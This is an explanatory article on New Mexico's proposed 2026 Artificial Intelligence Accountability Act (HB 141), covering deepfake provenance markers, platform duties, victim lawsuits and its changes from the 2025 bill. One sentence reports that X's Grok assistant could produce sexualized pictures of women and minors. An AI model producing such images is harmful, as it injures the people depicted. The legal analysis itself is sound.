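# New Mexico's proposed Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act

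## What is the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act was a New Mexico bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos and recordings of real people made with artificial intelligence (AI). Attorney General Raúl Torrez and state Representative Linda Serrato announced it on 15 January 2026, and Serrato introduced it a week later as House Bill 141 (HB 141). The bill died when the legislature adjourned on 19 February.

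The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 141* (2026) has four main parts. Companies that run large AI image, audio and video services would have had to put a hidden marker in what their systems make or alter, and to offer the public a free tool for reading such markers. Camera and phone makers would have had a similar duty to mark, for devices first produced for sale from 2028. Large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines would have had to preserve the markers, show users what they contain, and respond within 72 hours to requests to take a deepfake down. A person shown in a harmful deepfake could have sued whoever knowingly or recklessly spread it. Anyone who committed a felony with the help of generative AI would have faced an extra year in prison.

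HB 141 set no effective date, so the state's default rule would have applied. Hayne's (2026) *Agency Bill Analysis* for the state courts put the date at 20 May 2026, ninety days after the legislature adjourned. Clack's (2026) *Agency Bill Analysis* for the state IT department gave 1 July, which does not appear in the bill.

Reports also differ on the date of the announcement. *NM AG announces legislation to protect victims of AI deepfakes* (2026), in the University of New Mexico's student newspaper, the Daily Lobo, dates the Albuquerque news conference to Thursday 15 January, and two other local reports also give Thursday. New Mexico Political Report gives Wednesday, but its article is less reliable because the publisher drafted it with an AI research tool and left one of the tool's questions to its user in the published text.

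None of these reporters had the text of the bill, which Serrato had said would be released in full when the session opened on 20 January. They worked from the news conference and a fact sheet, and some of their descriptions differ from the bill. The Albuquerque Journal's *Leaders pitch law to regulate harmful AI images* (2026), for example, describes the extra year in prison as a penalty for people convicted of making harmful deepfakes. The bill applies it to any noncapital felony in which generative AI played a part, so a fraud committed with AI-written emails could have qualified too.

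### Generative AI, deepfakes and synthetic content

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train it on a very large number of existing examples, from which it learns patterns that let it make new material of the same kind. HB 141 likewise defines it as producing output that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of its training data. Many of these systems can also alter material that a user provides. So-called undressing apps, for example, turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

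According to The Daily Lobo, the US Government Accountability Office uses the word "deepfake" for recordings and photographs that look or sound genuine even though someone has used AI to manipulate them. Deepfakes usually show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. HB 141 does not use the word "deepfake" and instead uses two terms of its own.

The broader term is "synthetic content", meaning content that a generative AI system has produced or significantly modified, whether harmful or not. The hidden markers were meant for this content. It is less clear whether the term covers writing. The bill's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but its definition of synthetic content lists only audio, visual and audiovisual media. The list follows the word "including", so other media could also count.

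The narrower term, "deceptive synthetic content", comes closest to what most people mean by a malicious deepfake, and the takedown requests and the private lawsuits both depend on it. Synthetic content falls under it only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it realistically depicts conduct that the depicted person did not engage in;
- it makes that person identifiable;
- someone disseminated it without that person's consent;
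- a reasonable person would believe it to be authentic.

An AI-generated video of a school principal screaming at a pupil meets the definition if someone posts it without the principal's agreement, the principal is recognizable and never did this, and an ordinary viewer would think the video was real. An AI-generated picture of an empty mountain valley does not meet the definition because it shows nobody, though a service covered by the bill would still have had to mark it. A convincing fake made with an actor and a mask would fall outside both terms because its maker did not use a generative AI system.

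### Provenance data and the two kinds of disclosure

HB 141 defines provenance data as data used to verify the "authenticity, origin or history of modification" of digital content. It can be stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information that travels with a file, such as the date and camera model that a phone records with each photograph. Software can also embed it in the content itself by making changes to the pixels or sound that are too slight for a person to notice but that other software can detect.

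The bill divides provenance data into two types, based on whether it could be linked to a person. System provenance data describes the type of device, system or service that made or changed the content, and when and on which platform the content was publicly posted. Personal provenance data contains personal information, or details of a device or service that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. The free detection tool could have revealed only system provenance data. Someone who used it to check a suspicious video might have learned what kind of system made the video, but not who had asked for it.

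A disclosure is a marker stating that content is AI-made or where it came from. People can easily perceive a manifest disclosure, such as a caption reading "made with AI" across the bottom of a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. A latent disclosure is present in the file but hidden from the viewer, so it helps only people who check the file with the right software or use a platform that checks it for them.

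HB 141 made the latent disclosure compulsory and the manifest one optional. A company had to offer its users a visible label, but each user could decide whether to include it. Both state agencies' summaries miss this. Hayne describes a duty on services to label AI-generated content conspicuously, and Clack describes a mandate to include both kinds of disclosure. The difference is large in practice because someone making a deepfake to fool people would be unlikely to label it.

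Clack also asked for clearer definitions of the two disclosures, with some reason. The bill defines only the adjectives in their names, and it defines "latent" simply as "present but not manifest". To learn what a latent disclosure is, a reader has to find the separate clause on what it must convey, such as the company's name and the time of creation.

### The offices of Torrez and Serrato

New Mexico voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who heads the New Mexico Department of Justice (NMDOJ), a state agency separate from the federal department of the same name. The NMDOJ has its own criminal investigators, including a task force on internet crimes against children, and it also brings civil suits against companies on the state's behalf. Its *2024 Annual Report* highlights suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. In the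 Meta case, which Attorney General Torrez filed in 2023, the state alleges that the company's platforms put children at risk of sexual abuse and trafficking, the Albuquerque Journal reported. HB 141 would have expanded the department's civil role with new powers to investigate AI companies, platforms and device makers and to seek penalties from them.

The attorney general also gives formal legal advice to other state officials. In July 2025, for instance, *Opinion No. 2025-09* (Torrez, 2025) addressed Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham's questions about whether the state's existing law on AI in political advertising was constitutional.

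Torrez is a Democrat who studied law at Stanford, worked for the US Department of Justice and then became district attorney of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. He ran for re-election in 2026 against Sam Kane, a Republican, according to KUNM's *Torrez highlights his experience as Attorney General and active litigation strategy* (2026). Davis (2026) reported in *National blue wave brings a high tide for Dems in the high desert* that Democrats won every statewide race that November, so Torrez remains attorney general.

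An attorney general can propose a bill but cannot introduce one, so Torrez needed a legislator to do it. Serrato, a Santa Fe Democrat, represents District 45 in the state House of Representatives. She sponsored HB 141, and PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026), lists no cosponsors.

### What New Mexico law already covered

In January 2026 New Mexico had one law written specifically for AI, according to KUNM's *New legislation backed by NM Attorney General would create new penalties for*. That law, House Bill 182 (HB 182), amended the state's Campaign Reporting Act and took effect on 15 May 2024. It deals with "materially deceptive media", meaning images, video or audio made at least partly with AI that show a person saying or doing something that did not happen, and that are released to the public without that person's consent.

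HB 182 works in two ways, both set out in the enacted text in AGORA's *New Mexico HB 182 (Campaign Reporting Act)* (2024). The first is a labeling rule, which requires anyone who creates, produces or buys a political advertisement containing such media to include a disclaimer that AI has manipulated or generated the image, video or audio. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. In a sound recording, it must be read aloud at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in between if the recording is longer than two minutes. Satire and parody are lawful only with the same disclaimer. According to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, breaking the rule brings a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total.

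The second is the crime of distributing materially deceptive media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, within ninety days before an election. Justia's *Section 1-19-26.8* (2024) reproduces the current statute. The offender must know that the media is false and intend to change how people vote by misleading them, and the media must be reasonably likely to have that effect. Media with a clear disclaimer is exempt. A first conviction is a misdemeanor and a second is a fourth-degree felony. The person depicted, a candidate whom the fake has injured or is likely to injure, and groups that represent misled voters can also go to court over a violation and ask for an order to stop it.

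HB 182 is a narrow law. The Campaign Reporting Act's definition of an election excludes federal, municipal and school board contests, and HB 182 does not require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The Albuquerque Journal's *New AI disclosure rule in effect for primary election* reported that when the governor signed the bill, she wrote that the State Ethics Commission was concerned about its ability to enforce the law and that she shared the concern. She also said she planned to ask the attorney general for an official opinion on the law, and Attorney General Torrez addressed his July 2025 opinion to her.

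Sexual images of children were already criminal, whether or not AI had made them. The state's law on sexual exploitation of children, in Justia's *Section 30-6A-3* (2024), forbids possessing obscene material that depicts a prohibited sexual act, real or simulated, if the possessor knows or has reason to know that a participant is under eighteen. The material can be "any computer or electronically generated imagery". Justia's *Section 30-6A-2* (2018) shows that this phrase was in the code by 2018, well before today's image generators. An earlier amendment, the New Mexico Legislature's *HB 336* (2007), targeted the use of a child's image to depict that child in a sexual act.

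That is close to what "undressing" apps do, and prosecutors were using this body of law the week of the announcement. On 13 January the NMDOJ's task force arrested an Albuquerque man who had allegedly used AI apps to turn photographs of clothed children into sexual images. He faced 12 counts of sexual exploitation of a child, two of them for manufacturing such material, according to KUNM's *New Mexico man arrested for allegedly using AI to make child porn* (2026). The possession offense fits altered pictures of real children better than pictures of invented ones, because it depends on whether a participant "is a child".

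Adults had much less protection. According to Recording Law's *New Mexico*, an online legal guide, distributing someone's sensitive images without authorization is a misdemeanor in the state and a felony the second time. However, the statute's text does not cover AI-generated images. New Mexico also has no law on voice cloning, according to the guide, and no statutory right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's name and likeness. An adult depicted in a fake nude, or in a fake recording outside election season, could rely only on older claims such as defamation.

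The only other relevant law was the Unfair Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection statute, which dates from 1967. Ungovr's *New Mexico* (2026), a catalog of AI rules, treats it as the main legal basis for challenging deceptive or undisclosed uses of AI aimed at consumers. (The catalog also lists no AI-specific law in New Mexico, which overlooks HB 182.) The Unfair Practices Act could plausibly apply to a company that misled its customers about an AI product. It is poorly suited to a person who circulates a fake video of a neighbor or a former partner, because that person isn't selling anything. It also doesn't require AI companies to mark their output or platforms to keep the marks in place.

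## Why was it proposed, and how did it change from the 2025 version?

HB 141 was the second deepfake bill from Torrez and Serrato. In August 2024, Torrez was already working with state legislators on a way to make social media platforms more accountable for spreading deepfake pornography, according to Communications Daily's *New Mexico AG Will Follow Other States and Draft Deepfake Bill* (2024). Serrato introduced House Bill 401 (HB 401) in early 2025, but it died in committee. She and Torrez announced HB 141 in January 2026. It had much the same aims, but it required less of AI companies and platforms and exposed people who spread deepfakes to far larger damages.

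### The sponsors' reasons

Torrez focused on anonymity at the January news conference. He said AI allows people to do real harm to others without revealing who they are, and that hidden markers would let law enforcement trace illegal content to its source, The Daily Lobo reported. HB 141's markers would have only partly achieved this, since they identify the service but not its user.

He also argued that the state had to act because Congress had not. In an Albuquerque Journal opinion column, *New Mexico must lead on artificial intelligence*, Torrez wrote that years of hearings had produced no meaningful federal law on AI. That left technology companies to police themselves, and he thought their record on privacy and misinformation showed they could not or would not do so. On 13 January, two days before the news conference, the US Senate did pass a bill on sexual deepfakes made without consent,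 KUNM reported, but the bill also needed to pass the House to become law. The vote followed the news that Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, could produce sexualized pictures of women and minors.

The column lists several harms: sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, harassment, extortion and false political advertising. New Mexico's 2024 election law already covered some of this advertising. Torrez thought deepfakes were uniquely dangerous because anyone can copy and share them indefinitely, and the people they depict have almost no chance of erasing them. He concluded that victims should be able to sue and that the worst conduct should carry criminal penalties.

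Torrez justified the size of the penalties as a deterrent. HB 141 would have let a victim claim $1,000 for each view of a deepfake. Torrez accepted that this would be a very large sum if a million people clicked on it, but considered it appropriate given the harm. He made a similar argument for the extra year in prison, saying in KUNM's *New legislation backed by NM Attorney General would create new penalties* (2026) that criminals will use generative AI for fraud, theft and extortion, and that its speed and scale justify a longer sentence.

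Serrato talked more about what residents should get out of AI. She said in NM Political Report's *NM lawmakers propose AI Accountability Act to combat deepfakes and synthetic media* (2026) that New Mexicans had gone too long without protection for their data and the use of their images. HB 141 would have done much more to protect images than data. Its few privacy rules mostly concern the public detection tool and the names of plaintiffs in court. Both sponsors said they did not want to hold back the AI industry.

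The advocacy group Mothers Against Media Addiction also supported the bill. The group's founder, Julie Scelfo, called HB 141 a crucial step to protect children and families.

### The Gallagher case

The sponsors' main example was Richard Gallagher, a 68-year-old Albuquerque man whom the New Mexico Department of Justice had arrested that week over sexual images of children allegedly made with AI. He first appeared in Bernalillo County Metropolitan Court on 14 January on 12 charges.

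The fullest account is the Albuquerque Journal's *ABQ man charged with using AI to create child sexual abuse material*. The case began on 3 September 2025 with a tip from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about suspected abuse material sent from Albuquerque. NMDOJ investigators searched Gallagher's home on 9 December. In its request to keep him in jail until trial, the department said that they found sexual images of children on his phone and that he told them he had taken the original photographs from the internet. Torrez alleged that within months Gallagher had turned public pictures from Facebook and other sites into more than 4,000 images and videos, and had inserted himself into the abuse they showed.

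Court documents also describe signs of digital editing in one image, such as an extra arm on the child (NM Political Report, 2026). Investigators believe the suspect used readily available apps, including one called Polyverse. NM Political Report does not name him and gives his age as 39, but two Albuquerque Journal reports give it as 68. He faced up to 47 years in prison.

These are all still allegations. The January reports end with Gallagher's first court appearance, and news outlets don't appear to have reported a plea, verdict or dismissal since.

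Torrez called the case the first his office knew of in which someone had used AI to turn public pictures of children into images of sexual exploitation, and he hoped it would be a wake-up call for policymakers. But the case has weaknesses as an argument for HB 141. Torrez told Albuquerque business leaders that the alleged conduct was already a felony. Investigators found their suspect through an outside tip and an internet address, without any hidden marker. HB 141 would have added only one year to a possible 47-year sentence.

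Torrez told the same audience that the law lacked accountability for the companies that make such conduct possible. The Gallagher case is better evidence for that claim, since the alleged tools were commercial apps that anyone could use. But HB 141 would have required a company to mark these images only if its app had more than two million monthly US users, and it would not have banned any app from producing them.

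### What HB 401 would have required

New Mexico's *House Bill 401* (2025), formally the Artificial Intelligence Synthetic Content Accountability Act, would have covered AI content from creation to posting. Every developer of a generative AI system, however small, would have had to put an imperceptible watermark in the system's images, video and audio. Such a watermark is much the same as HB 141's latent disclosure. The watermark would have had to identify the content as synthetic, name the developer, and survive cropping, shrinking and other damage.

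Developers would also have had to test their watermarks with outside experts, before releasing a system and every year afterwards, by deliberately trying to make them fail (known as red-teaming). Testers would have checked whether someone could easily remove a watermark or add a false one to a genuine recording. A false watermark could let a person caught on camera dismiss real footage as AI-made. Developers would have had to publish summaries of the tests, send full reports to the attorney general, and report any serious flaw within 96 hours of discovering it.

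Social platforms with at least 100,000 users in New Mexico over the previous year would have had to label everything users uploaded. If a file contained readable provenance data, the platform would have used it to classify the file as fully synthetic, partially synthetic, nonsynthetic, or nonsynthetic with minor modifications. Otherwise, the platform would have had to estimate whether the content was AI-made, warn users that the estimate might be wrong, and give its method's approximate error rate. Users could have appealed against a label.

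HB 401 addressed anonymity most directly by requiring identity checks. Users would have had to prove their identity before posting content that purported to depict reality and that the platform had classified as synthetic or possibly synthetic. They could have used a government document, a face scan, or certain other methods, and the platform might have had to repeat the check as often as once an hour. The platform could have revealed a user's identity only under a court order. To get one in a civil case, a victim would have had to try to notify the user, produce evidence for every element of the claim, and convince the court that the need for disclosure outweighed the user's free speech rights.

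The person depicted could sue anyone who knew they had not consented and publicly spread the content intending to harm them. A successful plaintiff could recover legal fees and either actual damages or a fixed $10,000 in "liquidated damages".

HB 401 also made it a fourth-degree felony to knowingly spread a synthetic likeness of someone in order to harass, entrap, defame, extort or otherwise harm them. In a civil suit, a plaintiff had to show that the content realistically depicted something they had not done, and the civil section exempted satire that a reasonable viewer would not believe. The criminal section had neither limit, so an obviously fake AI cartoon of a mayor, posted to damage the mayor's reputation, could have been a felony.

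### Objections to HB 401

State agencies reviewed the bill in February 2025 and objected to most of its main parts. Clack warned on behalf of the state IT department that watermarking, testing and reporting would greatly increase agencies' costs for AI systems, because these requirements applied even to a contractor building an office tool that never depicted people. Smaller companies might not be able to afford compliance. Clack asked for an exemption for public bodies.

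Holloman's (2025) *Agency Bill Analysis* for the state courts found the identity checks vague. The bill did not explain how a platform should decide whether a post "purports to depict reality", or whether the hourly check applied to the user or to the content. Large social media companies typically verified only an email address, which would have fallen short of the new standard. Holloman also noted that "liquidated damages" is a contract law term for a sum the parties agree on in case one of them breaks the contract.

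The state's public defenders were concerned about the new felony. McNett's (2025) *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for their office, pointed out that distributing real intimate images of someone to harass them was only a misdemeanor on a first offense, while HB 401 would have made distributing fake ones a felony even on a first offense. McNett also asked to whom an "identifiable person" had to be identifiable, and whether a company could count as a person.

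*Fiscal Impact Report* (Lobaugh, 2025), an analysis for the Legislative Finance Committee, estimated that the bill could cost the state up to $3.1 million a year. About nine-tenths of that was for prosecutors and public defenders. The figure is rough because it assumes that each would need one more employee in every district. Lobaugh had asked the attorney general's office for its own analysis but had not received one.

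HB 401 never left the House Commerce and Economic Development Committee, as Route Fifty's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws* reported in May 2025. By then Torrez was among 40 attorneys general opposing a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. He cited HB 401 as the sort of law states should remain free to pass, and said it would have helped "unmask bad actors".

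### Between the two bills

Most legislators who followed the subject were in less of a hurry than Torrez and Serrato. DeDios's *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI* covers a July 2025 meeting of the legislature's science and technology committee, where Senator William Soules questioned whether the state should act at all. He thought a long technical bill would get many things wrong and soon be out of date, and he preferred to fund an agency that could adapt as the technology changed. Representative Christine Chandler replied that the state could not count on the federal government. Most of the committee's members pledged to work on a plan for the longer 2027 session.

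In December 2025 Serrato led an AI summit that, by her count, drew 140 people. It appears to be the 1 December event at Central New Mexico Community College in Albuquerque where, according to KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025), she and Chandler moderated a panel. The advice from outside the state was to keep legislation modest. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia legislator, said her own attempt at a comprehensive AI law had failed because her colleagues differed too much in their understanding of the technology and their comfort with it. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said states were increasingly choosing narrow protections, such as rules for AI in health care. Chandler, whose broad 2025 AI bill had also died in the House, planned to introduce a shorter one about transparency.

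According to the Albuquerque Journal, Serrato told reporters in January that people at the summit wanted to use AI for many legitimate purposes. But she said that to get the kind of AI sector it wanted, New Mexico would have to crack down on those who misused the technology.

### What changed in HB 141

| | HB 401 (2025) | HB 141 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | All developers of generative AI systems | Consumer services with more than two million monthly US users |
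| Outside testing of markers | Before release and every year | None |
| Platforms covered | At least 100,000 New Mexico users in a year | More than two million monthly US users |
| What platforms must show | A label on every upload | Any system provenance data in the file |
| Identity checks | Before posting realistic synthetic content | None |
| Camera and phone makers | No duties | Hidden marker by default, from 2028 |
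| Mental state needed for a lawsuit | Intent to harm | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Alternative to actual damages | $10,000 | $1,000 per view or interaction |
| Criminal law | New fourth-degree felony | Extra year for felonies committed with generative AI |
| State penalty per violation | $5,000 to $10,000 | $15,000 |

Neither Torrez nor Serrato appears to have publicly explained these changes, but several match the agencies' objections and may have been made in response. The two-million-user threshold would have spared small companies and most state contractors, and removing the testing rules would have lowered compliance costs for everyone else. The identity checks that Holloman found vague and the word "liquidated" are gone. HB 141 also defines a depicted person as a natural person, which rules out companies and resolves one of McNett's questions.

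The sponsors probably dropped the felony from HB 141 because Chandler had filed a separate bill for 2026 that covered the new crime, and kept HB 141 to civil claims and longer sentences. Chandler's bill made it a misdemeanor to distribute sensitive deepfakes without consent, and a felony to do so again. McNett had argued that the original felony was too harsh, but Torrez was evidently not persuaded, since he said that he and Serrato supported Chandler's bill but wanted the first offense to be a felony as well.

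HB 141 was stricter than HB 401 in civil court for people who share deepfakes. It required only recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of. Suppose someone forwards a convincing fake of a colleague taking a bribe because they find it funny. Under HB 401, the colleague would have had to prove an intention to harm, which the sender could plausibly deny. Under HB 141, it would have been enough that the sender disregarded the likely damage to the colleague's reputation. HB 141 also covered sending the video to a single person, while HB 401 covered only public dissemination. HB 141's damages of $1,000 per view would have exceeded HB 401's fixed sum at the eleventh view.

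HB 141 was simpler but dropped some useful provisions. Without identity checks, it provided no direct way to find out who had posted a deepfake, although anonymity was still Torrez's leading argument for the bill. It also did not require labels on every upload, so a fake without a marker could have appeared on a platform with no notice. HB 401 would have required at least a warning that the fake's origin was unknown. Two of the 2025 objections also applied to the new text. HB 141 did not specify whether a plaintiff had to live in New Mexico, which Holloman had asked about, or to whom a depicted person had to be identifiable.

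## What would AI companies, platforms and camera makers have to do?

HB 141's technical rules were meant to keep information about a file's origin attached to the file from its creation until someone else saw it. AI companies and camera makers would have attached the information, and large platforms would have preserved and displayed it.

### Which companies the bill covered

The bill calls the AI companies it regulates "covered providers". A covered provider offers consumers an online service, website, mobile app or application programming interface (API, which lets other software use a service) that lets people generate or substantially modify content with generative AI. The service must be publicly accessible in New Mexico and have more than two million active monthly users in the United States. The count is national because New Mexico has only about 2.1 million residents, so a state count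 would have covered almost no companies.

The threshold appears to count all of a service's users, including those who never use its AI features. A photo-editing app with three million American users would have qualified even if only a few thousand of them generated images. The bill does not define an active user or set a period for the count, so an app near the threshold could have had duties one month and not the next.

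The bill's requirements would mostly not have applied to developers that do not run a service for consumers. Someone who downloads a free image model and runs it on a home computer is not using an online service, so nobody would have had to mark the results. It is less clear whether the requirements would have applied to a company that sells access to its model through an API, because the bill lists only consumer-facing APIs and the customers for an API are usually software developers.

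"Large online platforms" are social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines, again with more than two million active monthly US users. The bill excludes broadband and telephone services. It does not define a mass messaging platform, so it is unclear whether a private chat app would have counted. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), which shares much of HB 141's wording, defines the term as a service that lets users send content to more than 100 people at once. A company could also have had both sets of duties, as X probably would have with its Grok assistant.

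The bill sets no size threshold for device makers. It covers anyone who produces a device for sale in New Mexico that can record photographs, audio or video, except companies that only assemble devices. Its examples are cameras, phones and voice recorders, but the wording is broad enough to include laptops, doorbell cameras and baby monitors. Clack's suggestion to exempt small businesses would have changed little for AI services and platforms, which already had the two-million-user threshold, but it could have exempted a small camera company.

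Section 9 would have exempted products and services that provide exclusively video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences" that users did not generate. For example, a streaming service could have shown an AI-made film without a marker, but a game that let players generate their own scenes would have fallen outside the exemption. California's law originally had the same exemption, a response to the video game industry's concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). An advocacy group told the committee that "interactive experiences" was vague because the law did not define it, and HB 141 did not define it either.

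AI companies and platforms would have had little time to prepare. Device makers had a later start date, but every other duty would have begun on 20 May 2026, three months after the legislative session ended. California, by comparison, enacted its platform rules in October 2025 and gave platforms until January 2027 to comply.

### Text and small edits

The bill probably did not cover text, although its definitions leave room for doubt. According to NM Political Report, the sponsors' announcement described markers in "images, audio, and video". The bill's definition of a covered provider lists the same three media, but only as examples. The earlier HB 401 excluded text from the content that companies had to watermark, but HB 141 dropped that exclusion.

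If text had counted, a chatbot company would have had to put a lasting hidden marker in every email and essay its system wrote, and it is hard to see how it could have done so. The California committee noted progress toward standards for watermarking images and video, but found the right approach for text "far less clear". The attorney general could have used the bill's rulemaking power to settle whether text counted.

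HB 141 also leaves open how much editing makes a real photograph synthetic. It counts a photograph as synthetic if a generative AI system has "significantly modified" it, but does not explain "significantly". Using AI to put a person into a photograph of a crime scene clearly qualifies. Using it to sharpen a blurry face or remove a stranger from a beach photograph might not. HB 401 had classed changes to brightness or contrast and the removal of background noise as minor modifications, so long as they did not significantly affect the content's meaning. California added a similar list, including cropping, resizing and changes to color, to its own law in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

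The definition also refers to media "that could reasonably be perceived as authentic", but this phrase describes one of the definition's examples and does not limit the whole definition. A company would therefore have had only a weak argument that it did not have to mark obvious cartoons.

### Creating an image

Suppose someone asks a large AI image service for a realistic picture of a local high school coach drinking beer on the team bus. The coach never did this. Under HB 141 the service would have had to hide a marker in the picture that conveyed four things, as far as was technically feasible:

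- the name of the company providing the service;
- the name and version of the AI system;
- the date and time of creation;
- a unique identifier, like a serial number, for that picture.

The marker would also have had to follow a recognized technical standard, be readable by a detection tool, and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The bill makes no allowance for technical feasibility in this last requirement, so a company that used the best marker available could still have broken the rule. People can strip many current watermarks with ordinary tools such as screenshot software. The bill does allow for feasibility in requiring the visible label to be permanent, even though users could leave that label out altogether. California's law, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, made the allowance for both.

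The service would then have had to offer the user a clear, conspicuous label, suited to the medium, identifying the picture as AI-generated. The user could have declined the label, and someone trying to embarrass the coach surely would have.

The bill requires AI companies only to offer this visible label as an option, and the sponsors' announcement lists only hidden markers under "Mandatory Disclosure". But the state courts and the IT department described the label as compulsory, and Brulotte's (2026) *Agency Bill Analysis* for the state broadband office also describes a duty to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure. The mistake is easy to make because the section on AI companies opens with the visible label and sets out detailed requirements for it.

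People disagree about whether visible labels are desirable. Josh Becker, the California senator behind the state's AI labeling law, came to think that they could mislead people into trusting anything without a label, and California has since removed the requirement to offer one. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the removal, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. An optional label like HB 141's is open to Becker's criticism and gives consumers little of that benefit.

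### Licensed systems and the 96-hour rule

AI companies often license their systems to other businesses, which build them into their own products. HB 141 would have required a covered provider to write the marking duties into these licenses. If the provider discovered "material noncompliance", it would have had 96 hours to revoke the license.

This would have extended the rules to businesses well below the two-million-user threshold. The maker of a greeting-card app with 50,000 users would have had no direct duty to mark the app's pictures, but if it licensed its image generator from a covered provider, its contract would have required it to. If an update to the app accidentally disabled the marker, the provider would have had to cut off the app within four days of finding out. The bill does not require the provider to give the app's maker a warning or a chance to fix the fault.

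The trigger for revoking a license was also broad. A licensee had to comply with the whole section on AI companies, so it could have lost its license for failing to offer the visible label. California's original rule, which also had a 96-hour deadline, applied only when a provider knew that a licensee had removed the system's ability to add the hidden marker. Even so, in September 2026 California replaced automatic revocation with a process that lets a provider notify the licensee, which then has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system. The California committee had said the new licensing language was meant to fit common licensing practices.

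HB 141's deadline for revoking a license started when the provider discovered a problem, but the bill did not require providers to check on their licensees, so a provider that never looked might never have had to revoke anything. After revoking a license, a provider can cut off a customer who uses its system over the internet, but it may have no practical way to disable a copy the customer has already downloaded.

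### Posting the image

The picture's maker now posts it on a large social network. HB 141 would have required the network to detect the system provenance data in the picture and add its own name and the posting date. The network would also have had to show users the available data and let them inspect or download it. If someone copied the picture to another large platform, that platform would have had to add its name and the date too. The file could have built up a partial record of where it had appeared, but not of who had posted it.

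The bill is unclear about how prominently a platform had to show the data. It requires a "user interface that discloses" the data, which a small information button might satisfy. California's version requires platforms to make the information available "clearly and conspicuously". The picture of the coach could have appeared on a New Mexican's phone with no obvious sign that it was fake, even though the platform had read the marker identifying the AI system that made it.

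The bill would have barred platforms from removing system provenance data that met a recognized standard. It would also have protected digital signatures, which are cryptographic codes that identify the person or organization vouching for information in a file. A news agency might sign a photograph so that readers can confirm the agency published it. The ban had no exception for accidents. Platforms routinely compress and resize uploads, which can damage the data, so California forbids only knowing removal, and only to the extent technically feasible.

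The duties fit search engines poorly. A search engine usually shows a small copy of a picture that another website hosts, so it has no posting date of its own to add and cannot change the file on that site. It could have added data to its own copy, but it is unclear from the bill whether that would have been enough.

### Checking the image

Every covered provider would have had to offer the public a free detection tool, which a parent who doubted the picture could have used. The tool would have had to accept uploaded files and web addresses, and let other software connect to it through an API. A newspaper could have used the API to check hundreds of reader-submitted pictures automatically.

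The tool California requires has to recognize only content from the provider's own AI system. HB 141 would have required a broader tool, one that let people read "provenance data embedded in content", apparently no matter who had put it there. That would have been more useful to the parent, who doesn't know which service made the picture. It would also have been harder to build, because a company's tool can read a rival's marker only if the two use compatible technology.

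The bill tried to make markers and detection tools compatible by requiring both to follow the standards of an "established standards-setting body". It defined this as a body that is "widely accepted commercially" and advances measurement science, technical standards and technology. Many organizations could meet that description, and the bill did not name a standard or require everyone to use the same one. Clack asked for explicitly defined standards so that markers and detection tools would work consistently across platforms. The criticism was fair, but naming a standard in the statute could have tied the state to technology that soon became outdated. Rules from the attorney general would have been easier to update.

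Clack also recommended drawing on the risk management principles of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and warned that the bill overlapped with an existing policy on using generative AI. The overlap was probably small, since Clack concluded that the IT department did not fit the definition of a covered provider.

The tool would have had to hide personal provenance data, and the provider could not have kept that data or the uploaded file for longer than was reasonably necessary to comply with that section of the bill. This limit would have mattered most to someone who uploaded a sexual deepfake of themselves to find out where it came from. But the bill sets no number of days, so each company would have had to decide what was reasonable.

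### The flaw in "system provenance data"

The detection tool and most of the platform duties depend on the definition of system provenance data, which has a serious drafting error. The definition requires data to describe both the type of device, system or service that made or changed the content and the date and platform of its public posting. Nobody has posted the picture of the coach when the image service creates it, so under a literal reading the marker in the new picture is not system provenance data.

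This would have undermined several of the duties. If the maker emailed the picture to the parent without posting it anywhere, the detection tool would have had to show nothing, because it could reveal only system provenance data. If the maker uploaded it to a social network, the network would have had no system provenance data to detect. The network was supposed to add its name and the date, but the data would not have counted as system provenance data until it included them. Until then, the ban on removing system provenance data would not have protected the original marker either.

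A judge would probably have avoided this result by treating the two items as alternatives, because the literal reading defeats the bill's purpose. But a company facing a penalty could have argued for the literal reading. California's definition requires "either" of two kinds of information, neither of which is a posting date. New Mexico's legislators could have fixed the problem by changing "and" to "or".

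That change would not have settled everything the tool could show. The bill requires AI companies to put some information in the marker that its definition of system provenance data does not mention:

| Information in the file | Who adds it | Could the free tool show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | AI company | Probably, as a description of the service |
| AI system and version | AI company | Probably, as the type of system |
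| Date and time of creation | AI company | Unclear, because the definition mentions only the posting date |
| Unique identifier | AI company | Unclear, and probably not if it could be linked to a user |
| Platform name | Platform | Yes |
| Posting date | Platform | Yes |

The creation time could matter a great deal to the coach. If the marker showed that an AI system made the picture on a Tuesday night, but the post claimed to show a trip the following Friday, the post would be plainly false. California's definition would allow a tool to show the time, because the definition includes any "information related to content authenticity" that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user.

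The bill's rules on digital signatures conflict in a similar way. The bill doesn't count the information in a signature as personal provenance data, which suggests that the tool could have displayed a photographer's signed name. But it also limits the tool to system provenance data, which excludes any information that someone could reasonably link to a person.

### Takedown requests

The coach could have asked the social network to take the picture down. HB 141 required large platforms to provide a way to make these requests and to respond to each within 72 hours, but it did not require them to remove anything. The bill did not define a response, so a platform might have claimed that an automatic acknowledgment was enough.

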